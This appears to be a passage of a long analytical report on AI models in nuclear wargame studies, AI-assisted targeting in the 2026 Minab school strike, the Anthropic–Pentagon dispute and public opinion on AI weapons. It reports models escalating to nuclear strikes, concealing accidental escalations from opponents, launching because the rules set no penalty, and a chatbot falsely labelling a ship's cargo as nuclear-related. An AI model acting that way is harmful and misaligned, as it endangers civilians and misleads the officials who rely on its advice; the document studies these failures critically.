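The bottom row covers three events. Gemini deliberately chose full strategic war once, by the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through the accident rule. In one case it had chosen a final warning (950), and in the other a campaign of several tactical strikes (725), which the program raised by the maximum of three steps. Payne explains this clearly in his main text, but he writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, which could easily mislead a hurried reader.

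GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, it lost all four matches against the other models and usually stopped short of nuclear strikes. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind, and its reasoning included the line "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

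The ladder has eight steps for concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model took any of them in about 650 choices. The most any model did to back down was return its forces to where they had started, which happened 45 times. Threats seldom worked, and the opponent moved down the ladder only a quarter of the time after a nuclear step of any kind.

The accidental escalations may be the most useful result for anyone worried about false alarms. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model disclosed to its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the instructions included this as an option to consider. Opponents treated the accidents as aggression. Real governments have sometimes done better, but a commander might expect this silence from an adviser that treats all private information as an advantage.

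### Two figures of 95 percent

King's College London announced the study in a press release titled *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The figure comes from Payne's results section, where it means that both sides made some kind of nuclear signal in 20 of the 21 games. At least one side did so in all 21. The mildest of these signals is an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", so the press release already strengthens the claim when its opening sentence refers to "threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios".

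The same press release quotes Payne as saying that 95 percent of games involved tactical nuclear use, a much more serious matter. His paper repeats this figure in a later discussion of the nuclear taboo, but the long appendix on results includes neither number. Confusingly, the release also says that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common" than signalling.

These claims can all be true because a game counts towards the 95 percent if either side crosses the threshold. The percentages in the table above imply that 32 of the 42 sides in the 21 games crossed it. If the ten that did not were spread over enough games, 20 games would still have at least one side that did. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond the mildest signal.

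"Tactical use" also seems to cover every choice at 450 or above, even the steps at 850 and 950, which are threats against cities rather than strikes. A game could therefore count as tactical use even if nobody had fired a nuclear weapon.

Roughly 4 to 11 percent of the models' choices were at 450 or above, so it is wrong to shorten either figure to "AI chooses nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time". Payne's appendix counts 28 such choices that were followed by another turn. This leaves out the last turn of each game, which can add at most two choices per game, or 42 in total. The full count is therefore between 28 and 70 of about 650 choices. Even with warnings and demonstrations included, the share is between 41 and 48 percent.

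Models can reach the tactical level in most games even if they rarely choose it, because each game gives them many chances. The average game had about 31 choices. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of reaching the tactical level, the chance that a game contained at least one such choice would be 1 − 0.9³¹, or 96 percent. Reaching that level in 95 percent of games therefore does not mean choosing it 95 percent of the time.

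The result is still not reassuring, because one nuclear strike is enough for a catastrophe. The share of games with a nuclear strike is therefore arguably the better measure of danger. But it measures the danger over an entire simulated crisis, so longer games would have raised it even with the same models.

### What the game rewarded

Payne's instructions strongly encouraged escalation. In the scenario in which Gemini chose strategic war, Payne warned that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and that success required decisive nuclear action, so Gemini more or less followed its instructions. In the alliance scenario, the instructions said that backing down would make allies defect, which helps explain why no model conceded anything. Conceding also meant losing territory, so the models had little reason to try it.

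The scoring counted territory, and nuclear strikes reduced both sides' forces, but there was no penalty for civilian deaths. In the game that Claude played against itself, one side was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat. Two turns later it threatened the other side's cities, while its opponent threatened only military forces, and it won outright. Wiener's machine, which won on points by sacrificing national survival, would have done well under these rules. The study is usually compared to *WarGames*, but one of Payne's models won every game, while the film's computer, WOPR, learns that nobody wins.

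Payne can fairly reply that all three models faced the same kinds of states and the same rules, yet Claude kept stopping at threats against cities and GPT-5.2 held back for dozens of turns. The differences must therefore come partly from the models. This supports his claim that the models have distinct habits, but not a claim about how aggressive they are in absolute terms, since different scoring might have made all three more peaceful.

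The effect of deadlines is also less certain than it looks. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while most of those with deadlines involved an imminent attack, the fall of a regime or an armed standoff. GPT-5.2 may have reacted to the higher stakes as much as to the deadline. Payne admits he cannot fully separate the two, though he thinks the deadline matters more. He mentions early rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back even when told it had to strike first, as long as nobody enforced the deadline. Those rounds would support his view, but he gives no figures for them.

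Most importantly, no people played the game. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use high by historical standards, but historical leaders were making real decisions rather than playing for points. Human players might have held back out of habit or horror, or they might have used nuclear weapons freely because nobody would die.

Two studies from 2024 had raised similar concerns. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented nations and found that most escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis between the United States and China to models and to national security experts. Payne writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive", but Touchent, whose experiment is described below, quotes the milder finding that they "can be more aggressive". The game offered no nuclear options, so it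 cannot show how often people would use nuclear weapons, which Payne's study also does not measure.

### The same model in other tests

Two later papers tested GPT-5.2 again under quite different rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for recommendations instead of staging a contest. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 questions. Each of eight models answered every question five times.

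In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of their answers and nuclear use in less than 2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, at 1.9 percent, but also recommended no escalation most often, at 58 percent.

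The country making the decision mattered a great deal. Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible mattered less. This raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five.

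In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear-armed state against a rival that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. The state's leaders expect the model to "WIN" a contest for a resource called oranium. Nine rounds have already happened, and the model decides only the last one, by choosing a level from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Touchent presented the task as an academic game because some models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. Nine models played it 30 times in each of three situations and four languages.

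Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched far less often in Japanese than in English, except when its side was losing badly. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of the runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When its side was losing badly, the rates were 97 percent in English and 90 percent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

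Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. The instruction to write out its analysis in English, the language it was already using, raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons centres on victims, and that reasoning in Japanese draws on it. This is plausible but unproven. He could not inspect the training data, and French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when it was winning.

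GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much depends on the rules.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power against another | "Tactical use" 1 time in 6 |
| Payne, with deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | "Tactical use" 8 times in 8 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
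| Touchent | Win against a rival that cannot retaliate | Launch in 93 to 100% of runs |

These rows count different things, so their figures should not be subtracted from one another. But if a model's rate of nuclear use can be almost zero or almost 100 percent, a headline can't report a single level of aggression for it. In one of Touchent's games, GPT-5.2 was already winning when it wrote that the rules set no penalty for a launch, and it launched. Hamilton's thought experiment describes the same kind of literal obedience, but here an actual model did it, in a game deliberately designed without a penalty.

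### Advice from a model

Jensen and colleagues found that models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent. An official who asks a model for advice will usually ask once, which is unwise because asking one of these questions again might produce a different recommendation after a nuclear one.

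Repeating the question reveals this kind of instability, but a consistent answer can still be bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. In Touchent's results, GPT-5.2 was extremely consistent about launching at a defenceless country. It would help more to also vary the question, by changing the stated goal, removing the deadline or asking in another language, and to distrust any recommendation that changes as a result.

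The options offered to a model also affect its answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing did not allow. A model advising from a fixed list of options can therefore look more rigid than it is. The same could happen when military staff ask software to rank plans they have already drawn up, which is closer to how armed forces use AI in real operations than having it play a head of state.

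Payne's games do not show what a government would do. His models had nobody to consult, no family in a target city and no voters or allies to answer to, and they could not pause the crisis while diplomats talked. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack it. He also raises the possibility that the nuclear taboo has lasted since 1945 partly through luck. The games cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that the models will use nuclear weapons more often than governments have. There is also no reason to treat any one of the three models as representative of a government, since the same state acted peacefully under one and took large risks under another.

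Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of those decisions. Officials could still follow a model's bad advice, and are most likely to do so in a crisis with a deadline. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under deadlines in the simulations, and an official facing one would have the least time to ask it again.

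## The 2026 school strike in Iran and the question whether AI chose the target

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military was using software that contained a language model to help select targets. That morning an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children, and within days people were asking whether an AI system had picked the school.

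### The strike and the two inquiries

The weapon was a Tomahawk, a missile that flies to coordinates its operators choose. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reports that three missiles struck the compound in quick succession while 170 to 264 pupils were there. President Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence, but Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* notes that debris at the site had traces of a US munition.

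The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website.

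There is still no final count of the dead. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives Iranian state media's figure as 168, most of them children. Fakti.bg gives the Iranian authorities' figure as 175, including 168 schoolgirls, so someone may have confused the total with the number of pupils. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 165 deaths. UN investigators counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), which matches their total of 178 deaths in two strikes, 22 of them at a sports complex in the town of Lamerd. About 120 of the dead in Minab were children, according to Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown*.

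The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation into the strike. In an Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a US official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and a formal investigation was under way. In May the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

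In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding back the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections. Hegseth told reporters on 20 October that the investigation was continuing, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. On 22 November, 72news.ru, a Russian site summarising an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the Pentagon had still not disclosed the cause of the strike.

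The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, reported on 17 September that it had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the building was not hit by a stray missile meant for the base. Anzalone, in *UN Report* (2026), writes that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. That is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that someone knew children were inside. The experts' finding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, is that the United States acted recklessly by aiming at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The White House and the State Department rejected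 the report, which is not legally binding.

### How a target passes through Maven

The Maven Smart System is targeting and intelligence software that the American company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises his account. Together with Military Times' description, it gives roughly this sequence:

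1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, communications and other intelligence, and combines them into a single picture of the battlefield.
2. It classifies possible targets and ranks them by importance.
3. It finds the unit best placed to strike each target and proposes a direction of attack and a weapon.
4. People check the target. They are supposed to confirm that the intelligence is current and that the strike would be lawful.
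5. A commander approves or rejects the strike.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. If so, Maven is decision support with a human in the loop. But the commander at the fifth step mostly sees a summary of the first four, so he may take a mistake in the stored intelligence for fact.

Maven's poor image recognition probably doesn't explain the Minab strike. Military Times reports that the system identifies objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time, but American databases already listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so nobody needed software to recognise it from the air. Better image recognition would have helped only if someone had used it to recheck that listing, which seemed settled.

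According to Military Times, Maven used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, in the second and fourth steps, to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder, a German technology site, reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is doubtful because Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software produced hundreds of coordinates and that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. The Decoder may have confused the targets struck with the targets suggested.

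None of this links Claude to the school. Claude may have ranked a site that was already on a list, written the legal note about it, or had nothing to do with it. The legal note could matter more than the ranking, because a tired reviewer would see a fluent explanation of why a Revolutionary Guard building is a lawful target as a second opinion, even though it only repeated the site's old label.

Maven plans strikes, which is a long way from planning a war, but the military is moving toward using AI for that too. Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit began with the company Scale AI in 2025, uses language models to help staff draft campaign plans and test them in simulations.

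### Competing explanations

On Science Friday, an American radio programme, one speaker mentioned speculation that Claude had mistaken the school for a military target. The journalist Karen Hao quickly added that nobody knew whether AI was to blame, and that US officials thought it unlikely. The suspicion was understandable, as Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, mentions reports that the US military had used Claude when it captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, and whether a human had verified it.

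Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing, blamed humans who had fed Maven old data. CNN's sources similarly said that Central Command had built the coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The military had held evidence against its own label for almost seven years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst recorded the change as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

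In a Guardian essay recommended by Longreads (2026), Kevin T. Baker argues that asking about Claude obscures the real concern. The US military had tried for years to shorten the "kill chain", the steps between detecting something and destroying it. People chose to remove human involvement from those steps, and the target package for the school "presented a military facility". On this view, the fault existed before any language model processed the data.

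The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports him on one point, that outdated data can lead to a strike on the wrong building without Maven. American forces bombed the embassy during the Kosovo war, before Maven existed, because of flawed intelligence, and killed three Chinese citizens. According to TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster, the CIA's director, George Tenet, later told Congress that database maintenance was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort". But the bombing doesn't show that Maven made no difference in 2026.

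According to Fakti.bg's summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg report, people involved in the investigation into the school strike said Central Command had relied too much on systems such as Maven and had used outdated images and incomplete data. They also said that opening with a very large attack had left less time to finalise targets, and that the military had reduced its resources for protecting civilians. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the original intelligence and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. It has since built tools that search the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies that human reviewers miss.

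Baker's and Bloomberg's explanations are largely compatible, since the neglected database explains why the label was wrong and overreliance explains why nobody corrected it. CNN's July report complicates both. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays three sources who said that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If that is true, the software gave a correct warning and people dismissed it. Overreliance is still possible, because people in a hurry can accept outputs that let them proceed while ignoring those that would slow them down.

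Sources still conflict over AI's role in choosing the target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school as a target, whereas The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg at length, says only that AI was part of a human process. General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he retired long before the war and was giving an opinion. He and EconoTimes could both be right, since a human could have approved a target that Maven proposed.

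The accounts also differ on the reason for the strike. The UN experts say the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. In the database account, the building was just an old entry on a list of facilities. Both could be true if a report placed the commander at the base and the database supplied the wrong building. The following records would settle most of these questions.

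| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who or what first proposed the school? | The target's history in Maven and on earlier lists, with dates and names |
| Did Claude process it? | Logs of the text that went into and came out of the model about this site |
| Did anyone see a warning? | Records of the alerts and of who dismissed them |
| Did the attackers expect a commander? | The intelligence report and the time it arrived |
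| Would a slower review have caught the mistake? | The time reviewers spent on this target and on the ones they rejected |

Answering the last question takes judgement as well as records, because nobody can rerun the review with more time. The other questions are factual, and the Pentagon can probably answer them already.

### The Chinese cargo ship

By contrast, the language model itself produced the falsehood about the Chinese ship that CNN reported in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the analyst, who worked for US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as being for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government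 product.

Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two of them described armed personnel preparing to board. The Pentagon did not comment. CNN's account is plausible but unconfirmed, and some outlets made it more alarming when they repeated it. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* includes "nuclear arms on board" in its headline, although the false report mentioned only components. The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, an agency report, moves directly from the ship to a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control, although the ship incident was plainly an error and not a case of AI rebelling.

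Officials caught the mistake because they rechecked the underlying evidence shortly before the planned operation. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources warned that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. One of the sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Many people could make such a mistake. TechRadar notes that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot service, within five months. In January, Hegseth had announced a strategy to speed up AI in intelligence and operational planning, among other fields.

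A simple precaution would be to label any passage a model wrote, attach the evidence for it, and keep the label and evidence when reformatting the report.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza had raised the same questions two years earlier. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, described two of the army's systems in the magazine +972 in 2023 and 2024, relying largely on anonymous intelligence officers. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender scores individuals on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, based on data such as their phones and contacts.

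Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army accepted it after a sample check found it right about 90 percent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of them would have had little or no connection to a militant group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was a man. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants, called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine every target independently.

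Lavender differs from the software in the Minab case because, as Abraham describes it, it generates suspects by statistical inference. Such a system will make errors even when its data is current. An up-to-date database would probably have saved the school in Minab, but Lavender could still mistake a man in Gaza for a militant because his phone habits resembled a militant's.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

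Claude was available to Maven because Anthropic had worked closely with the military. In July 2025 the company signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The agreement ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two exceptions.

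Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI models were too unreliable to control weapons by themselves, though he accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be needed for defence. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can buy records of where Americans go and what they read online, and a model can combine these scattered records into a profile of almost anyone.

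Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to do either, that the law already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The last argument has force because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, though it is weaker as a reason to compel a company to sell. In practice, the government's own lawyers also decide what counts as lawful until a court disagrees.

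On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said it contained similar limits. Claude was still part of Maven when the war began the next morning.

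Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that the government had likely punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling decided how much control a supplier may keep over the military use of its model.

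The dispute invited film comparisons. According to press accounts, a Pentagon official asked Amodei whether Anthropic would let Claude help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The two sides gave different versions of his answer, and Anthropic said it had already agreed to allow missile defence. The question resembles the countdown in *WarGames*, but it has little to do with surveillance or with weapons that choose their own targets. Skynet is also a poor match, because both sides were arguing about what people might order the software to do. Munroe's cartoon about obedient robot swarms and the people who command them is the closest match.

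The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* makes the model a character. It opens by declaring that Claude has "a lot to answer for", calls the model "he", and reports that it dislikes having helped select targets. Captain Kirk puts a computer on trial in much the same way in "The Ultimate Computer". Claude's expressions of regret are poor evidence of what it did in February, because a leading question can prompt them and Claude has no memory of its work in Maven.

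The column also asks why the military was using Claude at all if Anthropic had taken such a principled stand. The reason is that Anthropic's objections covered only the two exceptions. If a human approved the strike on Minab, the weapon was not fully autonomous, and Anthropic's terms permitted the role that Claude reportedly played. Software could contribute to a disaster without being used in either of the ways that the company and the Pentagon were fighting over.

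### What "AI did it" and "a human decided" leave out

Headlines that blame AI suggest that the remedy is a better model or no model at all. They draw attention away from the people who left two databases unconnected, cut the staff who protect civilians or set the pace of the first day. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) objects to the debate about AI for this reason and insists that Americans are to blame.

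The opposite claim, that a human decided, can be just as misleading, because it leaves out what that person could check. For example, if 10 of the 1,000 targets on a list are civilian buildings still labeled as military, a reviewer who compares every target with recent images and notices such mistakes nine times in ten would catch about nine of them.

| What the reviewer does | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left |
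|---|---|---|
| Compares every target with recent images | 9 | 1 |
| Has time to do this for one target in five | About 2 | About 8 |
| Compares every target with the old database | 0 | 10 |

The numbers are invented. In all three rows, a human approves every strike. In the last row, even a conscientious reviewer may catch no errors, because the software and the reviewer rely on the same faulty source. This is a common-mode failure, and a second reviewer using the same database would not help.

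The real pace is hard to judge from outside. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people were working at once, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. A fair account would need to include how long somebody spent on this particular school.

The law of war requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they cannot delegate that duty to software. What is feasible depends on how much time they have. The officers who faced false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 had minutes, because they could not choose when an attack would come. The United States chose the day this war began, and the building had stood in the same place for years. Only the report that a commander was inside could have given anyone a reason to hurry, so it matters a great deal whether that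 report existed and who checked it.

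## What the stories do to audiences, officials and AI models

People compared OpenAI's runaway agents to Skynet and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to *WarGames*. Such comparisons show that films give people a shared vocabulary, but not that the films changed what anyone believed or did. The evidence that stories have an effect is strongest for AI models, because researchers can train nearly identical models on different texts and compare the results. It is weaker for audiences, because in most studies researchers only ask people what they watch and what they fear. The evidence for officials is mainly anecdotal.

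### Opinion surveys

In a British survey published in 2019, Cave and colleagues presented their eight hopes and fears about AI to an online panel of 1,078 people. Those who had heard of AI rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. Respondents also used a similar scale to rate how likely each statement was to come true.

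| What AI might do | Excited | Concerned | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Let people live forever | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Become the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Lead people to prefer AI to one another | 8% | 51% | 18% |
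| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 8% | 51% | 35% |

Only the prospects of an easier life and a longer life caused more excitement than concern. Smarter weapons, which Cave and Dihal had classified as a hope, worried twice as many people as they excited. The prospect of computers becoming more powerful than people ranked third among the worries. The figure for people being replaced is hard to interpret because the statement combined jobs with relationships and socialising, which the researchers admit was an oversight.

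The survey provides little evidence that people get their picture of AI from films. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 14 mentioned fiction, and only two of them named *The Terminator*. But people were asked what AI is, not where their fears came from, and few people remember where they first came across an idea.

All this is now historical, because it came before most people had used a chatbot. The same is true of a British Science Association survey reported in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), in which 36 percent of the public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a later King's College London survey about more immediate worries, such as jobs and civil unrest. In that survey, two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation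 of AI companies even if it slowed development.

Several organisations polled the American public in early 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over military uses of Claude. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March, a week after the war with Iran began. Seventy-five percent agreed that any decision to kill in wartime should involve "meaningful human judgment" rather than be left "entirely" to AI. Eleven percent disagreed and 14 percent were unsure.

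The pollsters also asked whether armed forces should ever let AI weapons "decide on their own when to take a human life", with no person making the final decision. 57 percent were opposed and 29 percent were in favour. Since 75 percent had agreed with the first statement, at least 4 percent of the sample must have agreed with both, which are hard to reconcile. The pollsters may have confused some people by offering answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" to a yes-or-no question. The first statement is also very easy to accept, because hardly anyone wants to leave killing "entirely" to software, so the second is probably the better guide to how many people object to autonomous weapons.

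Another poll, of 1,976 adults, was taken on 25 February, three days before the war. According to Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, as did 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

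The sponsors of these polls have different politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI regulation, and Rocco, in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, presents its results as public demand for safeguards. A think tank that is usually wary of regulating technology sponsored the poll in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Both polls found that about three-quarters of Americans want a human involved, so the result probably does not depend on who paid for it.

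Opinion was less one-sided about the dispute between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Hegseth. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. YouGov (2026) found in the same week that more Americans supported limits on the military's use of AI than opposed them. It also found that 47 percent expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, while 16 percent expected mostly or entirely positive ones.

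The questions about lethal force measure opinions on delegating it to machines. Someone who worries that software will mistake a school for a barracks has good reason to want a human to approve each strike, even if they find the idea of a machine revolt silly. The 75 and 79 percent figures are therefore not evidence that Americans expect a machine revolt. The British figures for survival and for computers becoming more powerful come closer to measuring that fear, but they are from another country and years out of date.

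### Films and fear

Several studies have found that people who watch more science fiction have different attitudes to AI and robots from those who watch less, but the films may not have caused the difference. People who already fear machines may choose films about dangerous ones, or some other factor may lead people both to watch the films and to fear AI.

For example, suppose that half of 1,000 people follow technology news closely. Of these 500, 80 percent watch films about hostile AI, and 60 percent fear AI whether or not they watch the films. Of the other 500, 20 percent watch the films, and 20 percent fear AI, again whether or not they watch. Of the 500 people who watch the films, 260 fear AI, or 52 percent. Of the 500 who don't, 140 fear AI, or 28 percent. Viewers are almost twice as likely to be afraid, although the films have no effect in this example.

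A researcher who had asked about technology news could compare people with similar news habits, and the difference would disappear. But nobody can ask about everything that might matter. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random, so that any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published such an experiment on autonomous weapons in 2018. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and journalists often illustrate the subject with pictures from films. Young and Carpenter wrote on the political science site Good Authority that people often claimed science fiction influences this debate, but nobody had really tested the claim.

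Young and Carpenter varied whether a questionnaire reminded people of popular films before asking about autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had been reminded of such films. The researchers answered the question in their title, whether science fiction affects political fact, with "Yes and No".

The caution is justified, because the experiment randomized only the reminder. People had chosen which films to watch, possibly years earlier, so the link between viewing and opposition has the same weakness as in an ordinary survey. The experiment also could not test the effect of a lifetime of such films, because even people who got no reminder had grown up in a country where almost everyone knows the Terminator.

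The name "killer robots" seems to affect public opinion less than its critics assume. In earlier survey work, Carpenter found that people gave much the same answers whether a question used that name or "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that already existed. In a reply on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva (2016), a researcher who had built on her work reported that support for the weapons rose when the question presented them as more necessary. The two results are compatible, because being told that their side needs a weapon gives people a reason to change their minds that a different name does not.

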